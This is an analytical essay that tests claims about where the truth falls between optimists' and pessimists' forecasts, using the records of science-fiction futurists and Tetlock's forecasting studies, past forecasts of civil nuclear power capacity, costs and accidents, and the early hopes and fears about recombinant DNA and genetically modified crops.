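Graders can reach different verdicts on the same forecasts and outcomes. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) examined whether a poor record of past futurism was a reason to dismiss long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They are famous for their stories, so choosing them should not favor people whose predictions came true. The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column gives the success rate when ambiguous cases and near misses are counted as failures.

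| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate with them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks much less of Heinlein, who got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, excluding ambiguous ones.

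A stricter grader could fairly count near misses as misses. Some of the grades are also doubtful. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader noticed that the graders had accepted Heinlein's forecast of a continent-wide electronic "brain" controlling all aircraft, apparently based on autopilots and an airborne command post. The person who collected the data agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, and added that most of the entries are very far from the cleanly worded questions that forecasters use today. Another reader doubted that the choice of writers was neutral, because writers whose science fiction ages badly may be less likely to be counted among the Big Three.

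The gap between generous and strict grading is wider for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold forecasts. Karnofsky summarises two assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. The predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. Of the predictions for 2019, 52 percent were false, and together with the weakly false ones they outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because such bold predictions were hard to get right, but a grader who accepted only predictions that came true as written would call it poor.

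There is no agreed standard for judging a forecasting record. Whether getting half of one's predictions right is impressive depends on how surprising they were. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasters with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight continuation of the existing trend, but studies of long-range forecasts rarely include one.

### Tetlock's experts

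The psychologist Philip Tetlock included baselines in his almost twenty-year study of political and economic forecasting. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance, and they lost to simple rules that projected the recent past forward.

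Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas, made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Yet when he averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the result beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes. The hedgehogs held diverse views, so their more extreme mistakes tended to cancel out.

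This is the best evidence in these studies for combining the opinions of committed people who disagree. It isn't enough to support the midpoint claim, because Tetlock's averages pooled many forecasters, whereas the midpoint uses only the two ends of a debate. A hedgehog also isn't necessarily an extremist about technology, since someone can have one big idea and expect very little to change. According to Muehlhauser, the book's results mostly concern events one to five years ahead. They also suggest an alternative to the midpoint. If projecting the recent past beats most experts, and if steady trends explain why forecasts about computing did well, a forecaster with good data on a trend may do better to extend it than to take the midpoint between two camps, even when the result is outside both camps' forecasts.

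Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored longer-range forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.

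Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, clearly better than the other forecasters' 0.057. When specialists gave a country a better-than-even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

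The direction of the errors matters more for the middle heuristic. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated how often borders would change, although the second error was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. Lowering every alarming forecast would have improved the nuclear forecasts and worsened the border ones. The result is only suggestive, because the samples were small and Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right.

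The same study shows that people who dismiss a danger can score well because the forecast period happened to be calm. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 5 percent that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war in those ten years would have reversed the ranking. They recommend a scoring rule that penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, though no rule could correct the scores after a catastrophe that left nobody to calculate them.

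### What a hit rate leaves out

Most of these studies count how often forecasts came true, not how often outcomes fell between two camps' forecasts. If the camps forecast 40 and 60, the hit rate is zero whether the outcome is 50 or 70, but only 50 lies between the forecasts.

Many of the scored forecasts were predictions that something would or would not exist, so no outcome could fall between two opposing forecasts. For example, among the military forecasts that Kott and Perconti collected, one was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms.

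The documents Mullins used could supply some of the pairs of opposing forecasts needed to test the bracketing claim. They include *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned of collapse if population and industry kept growing. Mullins scored each forecast separately, so the results do not show how often the truth lay between Kahn's expectations and the Club of Rome's.

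## Nuclear power

Civil nuclear power suits the scoring sheet well because forecasters gave quantities and years, and governments counted the reactors that were later built. The main outcome measure is installed capacity in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor. Cost and harm are harder to score because the two camps seldom gave comparable figures for them.

### Capacity in 2000

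In 1975 the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published Goodman and Krymm's survey of forecasts, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. It included the US Atomic Energy Commission's December 1974 forecast of 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in the United States in 2000, and 2,450 to 3,950 GW worldwide. The IAEA's most likely figure for the world was 3,600 GW. About 92 GW existed at the time.

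EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), from the US government's energy statistics agency, puts American capacity at the end of 2000 at 97.9 GW. The position score is therefore:

(log 97.9 − log 850) / (log 1,400 − log 850) = (1.991 − 2.929) / (3.146 − 2.929) ≈ −4.3

The official low forecast was 8.7 times too high. On a log scale, the outcome fell below it by more than four times the distance between the low and high forecasts. The midpoint of the two forecasts on that scale, 1,091 GW, was even less accurate, at 11 times too high.

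The forecast for the world was nearly as far off. IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) gives nuclear capacity in 2000 as 350 GW, which scores −4.1 and is one seventh of the low forecast. The IAEA's most likely figure was more than ten times too high and exceeded the world's total generating capacity from all sources in 2000, which was 3,165 GW.

Forecasts over shorter periods were also poor. Goodman and Krymm collected successive forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The actual figure was 51.8 GW.

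| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The oldest forecast was the closest. The 1974 forecast was still twice the actual figure, although any reactor due to run in 1980 should have been under construction by then. The forecasts of 40 and 151 were made nine years apart, and nothing suggests that whoever produced the lower one doubted nuclear power, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the low and high forecasts and report that the outcome fell between them.

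### Who spoke for the pessimists?

Both ends of the 1974 range came from a body whose duties included developing nuclear power, so the range reflects uncertainty among enthusiasts and leaves out sceptics. Many opponents asked governments to stop licensing reactors or to close existing ones, rather than making forecasts.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated the effects of meeting such demands. Its report, GAO (1979), appeared within two months of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. The report considered three cases. The first was an almost immediate moratorium, under which only plants more than three-quarters complete could open. The second allowed no new construction permits but let utilities finish every plant that already had one. The third assumed that the accident did not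 affect the long-term growth of nuclear power.

| Year | Near-immediate moratorium (GW) | No new permits (GW) | Trends continue (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 51.8 |
| 1985 | 64.3 | 109.7 | 109.7 | 79.4 |
| 1990 | 64.1 | 152.0 | 172.0 | 99.6 |
| 2000 | 59.1 | 147.0 | 340.0 | 97.9 |

Capacity in 2000 was a third below GAO's "no new permits" case, even though the United States never adopted such a ban. GAO had assumed that all 91 reactors with construction permits would eventually run, but utilities cancelled many of them. Even its forecast for 1980, made only a year earlier, was about a quarter too high.

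The result for the bracketing claim changes if the low forecast is the moratorium figure of 59.1 GW. With the commission's 1,400 GW as the high forecast, the outcome scores 0.16 and the claim holds. But this pairing breaks the rule about dates, because the low forecast was made more than four years after the high one and after a major accident. A fairer high forecast is 380 GW, the top of the Department of Energy's range just before Three Mile Island. With that forecast, the outcome scores 0.27, and the midpoint claim barely passes on the log scale, where the midpoint of 150 GW is off by a factor of 1.5 and the moratorium figure by 1.7. The midpoint claim fails on the linear scale, where the midpoint is off by 122 GW and the moratorium figure by only 39 GW.

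An opponent who wanted every reactor shut by 2000 would supply a low figure of zero. With the commission's 1,400 GW as the high figure, the outcome then scores 0.07 on the linear scale. If the low figure is instead set at a single one-gigawatt reactor, because a log scale can't include zero, the log score is 0.63. With a low figure of zero, the case also can't fail the test by falling below the range, since capacity can't be negative.

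All of these passing scores depend on treating a demand as a forecast, which is doubtful. People who call for a moratorium are describing what they want, and many may expect to lose. GAO also warned against reading its cases as definitive forecasts, though it thought they described the reasonably achievable maximum and minimum.

### Forecasts after 1979

Official forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000 fell quickly. According to GAO, the forecast for the US fell from 1,090 GW in 1974 to 450 to 800 GW in 1976 and 300 to 380 GW by 1979. Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development* forecast 1,030 to 1,650 GW for the world in 1980. The IAEA's world forecast was 502 to 702 GW in 1985, 404 to 430 GW in 1990 and 367 to 375 GW in 1995. The low end of each world forecast was above the actual 2000 figure of 350 GW.

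Other forecasts from the 1990s were too low. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (2005), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) consistently underestimated nuclear power in 2000, even as late as 1999, mainly because of its figures for the United States. After Chernobyl in 1986 and years of argument over waste, EIA did not anticipate that owners would extend the lives of old reactors and run them more efficiently. Its 1996 outlook projected that 40 percent of American nuclear capacity would retire over roughly two decades, but capacity fell by less than 1 percent between 1995 and 2015.

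The IAEA did much better in 2000, when it published a range of 300 to 520 GW for 2020. Kim's *IAEA Raises 2050 Nuclear Power Generation Forecast* gives the actual figure as 393 GW, which scores 0.49. On both scales, the midpoint of the range is closer to the actual figure than either end is. Unlike the 1974 range, this one allowed for decline as well as growth. In 2000, EIA made a single projection for 2020 of about 303 GW, which it had raised to 411 GW by 2005.

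Forecasts are rising again. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the IAEA has raised its projections for the sixth year running. It projects that world capacity will grow from 377 GW at the end of 2025 to 641–1,045 GW in 2050 and 696–1,284 GW in 2060. These forecasts can't be judged yet, but as in 1974, even the low case requires strong growth. Capacity rose by only 27 GW between 2000 and 2025, and reaching the low figure for 2050 would take another 264 GW. If capacity stayed at 377 GW, the score in 2050 would be −1.1.

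World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) links the International Energy Agency's latest upward revision to disruption caused mainly by war in the Middle East. Forecasters in 1974 also took an oil shock into account, and their forecasts were still too high.

### Why the early forecasts were too high

The IAEA expected its forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40 percent of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was 3,165 GW, and the nuclear share was 11 percent. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 2.8 for total capacity and 3.6 for the nuclear share, which multiply to give the tenfold overestimate of nuclear capacity.

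The first error was to assume that past growth in electricity use would continue. Before the oil crisis, according to Goodman and Krymm, planners firmly believed that use would keep growing by 7 to 8 percent a year for the rest of the century. At 7 percent, demand grows more than fivefold in 25 years, but world generation only doubled between 1980 and 2005, growing by 2.9 percent a year. GAO had lowered its assumption for the United States to about 4.5 percent a year until 1990 and 3.75 percent after that, but EIA's figures imply growth of about 2.6 percent a year between 1980 and 2000. GAO also warned that limiting nuclear power without other action would probably cause serious electricity shortages in the 1980s. Nuclear capacity turned out lower than in GAO's "no new permits" case, and no lasting national shortage followed.

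Extending steady trends worked well in computing forecasts but not in forecasts of electricity use, which had also grown steadily for decades. That trend ended when fuel prices jumped and economies slowed. The error was larger in nuclear forecasts because new reactors were expected to supply much of the growth.

The forecast of nuclear power's share was wrong for several reasons, and people at the time disagreed about how much each mattered. Goodman and Krymm listed design changes, construction problems, component shortages, regulatory and legal disputes, and the difficulty of financing expensive plants when interest rates were high. They still thought the economic case for nuclear power had become very strong, because nuclear fuel would cost at most 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, against 16 mills for oil, and the saving would repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three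 or four years.

Reactor orders worldwide still collapsed, from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978, so the decline began well before Three Mile Island. Krymm and Charpentier concluded that neither economics nor technical trouble could explain it, and blamed "human and political factors". They pointed to a plant that was finished and fully paid for but had not been allowed to open.

*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 EIA article by Gielecki and Hewlett, gave economics a much larger role. Slower growth in electricity demand had reduced the need for large new plants of any kind. State regulators had stopped more or less guaranteeing that utilities could recover construction costs from customers, which made slow, expensive projects risky. Stricter safety rules after Three Mile Island kept existing reactors out of service for long periods, waste disposal remained unsolved, and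 few communities would accept a new plant nearby. By 1994, utilities had finished no American reactor ordered after 1973. North America had 94 reactors under construction in 1980, but the number in operation rose by only 49 over the following decade.

The later account is more convincing because public opposition raised costs. Lawsuits and new safety requirements delayed construction, and delays add to the interest owed on a plant before it sells any electricity.

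### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast about the cost of nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In a 1954 speech to science writers, he predicted that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. In the same passage, he predicted an end to famine and a much longer human lifespan.

Strauss's speech dealt with fission, the process used in today's reactors. Defenders of the industry have argued that his prediction referred to fusion, on which the commission was then doing secret research. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, when asked on the radio about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the prediction and said it might soon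 come true. In 1955 he said fusion power was very far off.

But Strauss told his audience that the prediction was his own and that a government body should not indulge in predictions. He wasn't speaking for the industry either. Power companies were annoyed, and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss also gave no price or year, and a service without a meter, which he compared to water, need not be free. The often-quoted remark therefore can't serve as the optimist forecast on the scoring sheet.

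Construction estimates make a better test, since utilities published them before building. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost an average of $2,959 per kilowatt, compared with the $938 utilities had projected, excluding interest and in 2006 prices. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the estimate, while those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times as much. Experience did not end the overruns in the United States. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, completed in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. South Korea, which built a series of similar reactors, did reduce its costs.

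These figures show that the builders were too optimistic, but they don't test the bracketing claim. Testing it would require sceptics' cost forecasts for the same reactors, made when construction began. If the sceptics expected those reactors to cost only twice the official estimate, they were too optimistic as well.

### Accidents and deaths

WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's first major accident study, appeared in 1957. It estimated that if a reactor near a large city released half of its radioactive contents, the accident could at worst kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The commission thought such an accident extremely unlikely, so it would be a mistake to score the 3,400 deaths as a prediction.

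The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. The worst accident it considered would kill about 3,300 people soon afterwards and perhaps 45,000 later through cancer, with an estimated chance of one in a billion per reactor per year. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

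The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of nuclear safety, was much more pessimistic than the Rasmussen study. According to *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) by Bernard Cohen, a physicist who defended nuclear power, the group expected one meltdown in every 2,000 reactor-years, with an average of 5,000 deaths, while the Rasmussen study's average was 400.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which implies one meltdown at the official rate and ten at the critics' rate. Five large commercial reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That gives a position score of 0.70. Counting Fukushima as a single event, since one tsunami disabled all three reactors, lowers the score to 0.48. Including smaller and experimental reactors that partially melted would raise the score.

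However, both forecasts were for American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. The United States has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The official rate implies 0.25 meltdowns over that period, and the critics' rate implies 2.5. The actual count is again between the two forecasts, but a single accident is very little evidence.

Deaths are harder to score because the actual toll depends almost entirely on Chernobyl, and estimates of its toll vary widely. Multiplying each side's meltdown rate by its average toll per meltdown gives 400 deaths over 20,000 reactor-years using the official figures and 50,000 using the critics'. At Chernobyl, about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. By 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, attributed fewer than 50 deaths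 directly to radiation, but projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). A report commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths.

These estimates differ mainly in how they treat small doses. If risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, a tiny extra risk spread over hundreds of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths. Nobody can check the total by counting, because those cancers would be too few to detect among the far larger number that occur anyway.

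The score depends on which estimate of deaths is used. Fewer than 50 deaths would be an undershoot, 4,000 scores 0.48, 16,000 scores 0.76, and 60,000 is a slight overshoot. Most of the range supports the bracketing claim, but a scorer who counts only attributed deaths will conclude that both sides were too alarmed. None of these figures includes deaths caused by evacuation, which at Fukushima far outnumbered those attributed to radiation.

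### Scoring the three claims

| Measure | Low and high forecasts | Outcome | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity in 2000, official range of 1974 | 850 and 1,400 GW | 97.9 GW | Undershoot (−4.3) | Fails |
| US capacity in 2000, moratorium and official high of 1979 | 59.1 and 380 GW | 97.9 GW | Holds (0.27) | Holds on log, fails on linear |
| Construction cost | Utilities' estimates only | About three times the estimate | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |
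| Meltdowns in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 and 10 | 5 | Holds (0.70) | Holds |
| Deaths in 20,000 reactor-years | 400 and 50,000 | Disputed | Depends on Chernobyl | Depends on Chernobyl |

The no-extremes claim holds for civil reactors, leaving nuclear weapons aside. No accident came near the threshold for catastrophe, and nuclear power did not double the growth rate of the world economy. Hunt reports that it supplied 8.4 percent of the world's electricity in 2025.

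The bracketing claim is best supported by the meltdown rate, for which two opposed groups gave figures for the same quantity. On capacity, the claim fails against the only 1974 forecasts that gave numbers, and it holds for later ones only if a policy demand is included. The midpoint claim is weaker still. In the mid-1970s, a planner who took the log midpoint between the commission's 1,400 GW and a moratorium at 59 GW would have expected 288 GW, nearly three times what the country had in 2000.

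## Recombinant DNA and genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms, raised hopes and fears about laboratory accidents, crops, medicine and altering human beings. Forecasts in these four areas turned out so differently that each area needs its own score. The forecasts are vaguer than those for nuclear power because biologists and their critics seldom gave a quantity and a date.

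### The alarm of 1974

The basic method uses enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. TIME's *Doomsday* explained in April 1977 that an enzyme found by Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco left a short single strand at each cut end, and that these "sticky" ends let unrelated fragments join. A researcher attaches a fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

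The first alarm about recombinant DNA came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard that the combined DNA might go into *E. coli* and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Nobody had evidence that SV40 caused cancer in people, but Berg put the plan aside, and nobody carried out the experiment.

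Boyer's enzyme made such experiments much easier, and by 1974 several laboratories were planning them. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria, and might spread cancer through the human gut. They based the request on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

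All researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous, and to keep deferring a few experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of funding.

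Biologists were still arguing about the dangers in 1976, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* described three schools of thought among equally informed scientists. One considered accidental dangers "wholly speculative and exaggerated". Another also thought them speculative but wanted containment in proportion to the possible hazard. The third saw real danger in the many things that could go wrong, and recommended doing much more of the work in maximum-security laboratories. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, feared that bacteria and higher organisms would begin exchanging genes in ways that nobody could reverse. TIME reported that the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis was so confident of its safety that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA.

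### A result at the optimists' end

Twenty years after the conference, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the "overwhelming assessment" was that those who had seen no risk at all had been right. By then researchers had done millions of experiments, and nobody had documented a public health hazard from any application of the technology.

A suitable outcome measure is the number of people outside laboratories known to have fallen ill because of an escaped recombinant organism. The optimists forecast zero, and the outcome was zero. The pessimists never gave a number, which would normally make the case impossible to score. Here, however, the position score on the linear scale is 0 whatever positive number they might have given. The midpoint claim fails because the midpoint is always further from the truth than the optimists' forecast.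 The bracketing claim holds only technically, because the outcome is exactly at the lower end of the range and the number of illnesses cannot be negative.

Someone who had chosen a forecast midway between the extremes in 1975 would have wrongly expected moderate harm, perhaps an occasional outbreak near a careless laboratory. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think danger was more likely than not. A large enough catastrophe can justify precautions even if it is unlikely. The cautious scientists' forecasts were still less accurate than those of people who considered the risk even smaller.

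### How secure is the verdict?

Berg and Singer had reason to call the field safe, since both had spent their careers in it and were arguing against new restrictions in their article. But they had also led the call for caution, and admitting that their opponents had judged the danger better did not help their reputations. Later assessments agree with them. Grace, whose institute works on risks from AI and who might have liked an example of scientists averting a disaster, concluded that the dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent". For the fiftieth anniversary, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) wrote in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of dangerous new microbes appeared to have been "greatly overstated". Both are microbiologists, so none of these judgements comes from a critic of the field.

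A more serious objection is that the rules may have prevented the harm. Practice before Asilomar was lax. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and drawing cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. Many newcomers to the field had little training with dangerous microbes, and Grace credits the conference with forcing them to learn.

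The record after the rules were relaxed counts against this explanation. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated in practice and good high schools were teaching them, still without a documented hazard. If containment had been preventing serious accidents, they should have become more common as it loosened. The weakened *E. coli* was also hardier than its designers believed, according to Grace, so one of the main safeguards was partly defective, and no harm resulted. This evidence is weaker for the most dangerous experiments, because regulators relaxed the rules first where they had most reason to think the work safe. Warnings can prevent the harms they predict, which complicates any record like this one, but that probably explains little here.

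Biologists also learned why the work was safer than they had feared. Davis had argued that new recombinants would compete poorly with natural microbes, and that becoming a pathogen is difficult. Researchers then found that DNA moves between species in nature, which undermined Sinsheimer's belief that the experiments were breaching a natural barrier between species. Grace notes that scientists did not know this at the time of Asilomar. She found no strong argument for safety that they clearly should have accepted in 1975, and today's scientists disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

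"No documented hazard" also does not quite mean no harm. FAS warned in 1976 that tumours might take decades to appear. Fifty years is long enough to rule out an epidemic of cancer from gut bacteria, but a handful of extra cases would be as hard to detect as those from small doses of radiation. The outcome also depends on the origin of COVID-19. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, rejects the claim that the pandemic came from "gain of function" research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become. The escape of an engineered virus would change the outcome on this measure from zero to millions of deaths, though the escape of an unaltered one would not count.

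The verdict also does not cover deliberate misuse, which the organisers of Asilomar left off the agenda. FAS predicted a biological threat that might "before long" rival nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was building a secret bioweapons programme at the time, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. But Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented biological attack by one state on another in the following fifty years. David Baltimore, one of the conference's organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones.

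The results of old experiments may also be a poor guide to new ones. At the anniversary meeting in February 2025, researchers discussed "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules normal life uses and might evade immune defences. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had joined a call for a moratorium on mirror life, said that scientists in 1975 were talking about combining properties of existing organisms, not engineering something that does not exist in nature.

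### What the enthusiasts promised

The early forecasts of benefits were more specific than the warnings. The table lists seven of these forecasts, from FAS and TIME, and the date when US regulators first approved a product matching each.

| Forecast of 1976–77 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Human insulin made by bacteria | Approved in 1982 |
| Growth hormone | Approved in 1985 |
| Vaccines made from a virus's coat protein | Approved in 1986, for hepatitis B |
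| Clotting factor for haemophilia | Approved in 1992 |
| Crops that take their nitrogen from the air | None on sale |
| Engineered bacteria that clean up oil spills | Not in routine use |
| Altered mouth bacteria that reduce tooth decay | Not in routine use |

The successes all needed a cell in a factory to make one protein, usually from one gene, while the failures needed a living organism to do something complicated in a field, an ocean or a mouth. Nitrogen fixation, for instance, depends on many genes working together and on an enzyme that oxygen destroys. Discounting every forecast on the list by the same amount would have been too pessimistic about the drugs and too optimistic about the crops.

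Even the drugs took longer than scientists at Asilomar expected, according to Berg and Singer, because manipulating genes for useful purposes was harder than expected. The number of products did not begin to grow steadily until the mid-1980s. But some doubts about the technology were also mistaken. By 1978 researchers had used synthetic genes to make *E. coli* produce two human hormones, somatostatin and insulin. In April 1976 FAS had reported growing speculation that bacteria might never make proteins from the genes of higher organisms, which would have ended the hope of using bacteria to make drugs.

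Berg and Singer also recall that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how far the methods would spread. By 1995 the methods dominated biological research and had reached palaeontology, anthropology and forensic science. This spread seems to have exceeded both camps' expectations, but neither camp had given a figure for it, and some people did foresee the direction. A British working party under Lord Ashby reported in January 1975 that the greatest benefit would probably be a rapid advance in understanding how genes act. TIME expected researchers to eventually locate and study every human gene.

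### Crops

The Ashby working party thought genetic engineering might let crops grow in a wider range of climates and get nitrogen from the air. In 1981 TIME's *Shaping Life In the Lab* raised the prospect of "self-fertilizing food crops" starting a new green revolution. When farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996, most of the crops had one of two simpler traits: they survived a weedkiller that would normally kill them, or they made a protein poisonous to certain insects.

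Farmers adopted these crops quickly. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA), which promotes them, counted 1.7 million hectares worldwide in 1996 and 190 million in 2019. In 2006 it forecast that 20 million farmers in 40 countries would plant 200 million hectares by 2015. By its own count, up to 18 million farmers in 28 countries planted 180 million hectares in 2015. The forecast was about 10 percent too high on area and more than 40 percent too high on countries. ISAAA had judged demand well where governments allowed the crops but overestimated how many governments would allow them.

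Testing the bracketing claim also requires a forecast from doubters. In a 1999 report, Deutsche Bank analysts told investors that "GMOs are dead", referring to genetically modified organisms. If they meant that the area planted with genetically modified crops would never exceed that year's 40 million hectares, the 2015 outcome scores 0.93, close to the enthusiasts' forecast. But the analysts gave no such figure, and the two forecasts are seven years apart, so the score is only an illustration.

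The evidence on yields is mixed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and had cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no sign that the crops had made national yields in the United States rise faster than before. Both findings can be true because protection from insects helps most where farmers were losing much of their harvest, as in many poorer countries. American farmers already had other ways to control pests, and ordinary breeding had been raising their yields for decades. The average gain of 22 percent is valuable but smaller than the gains of the green revolution.

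Golden Rice did much worse. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and in July 2000 TIME claimed on its cover that the rice could save a million children a year. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and one with more followed in 2005. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, and the benefit has been close to zero. Supporters blame regulation and activists for the delay, while critics point to the early technical problems.

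The worst fears about health have not come true either. The National Academies found no substantiated evidence that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Their committee compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them, and found no differences that it could attribute to the crops. Such a comparison could miss a small effect, but probably not the widespread illness that some opponents predicted.

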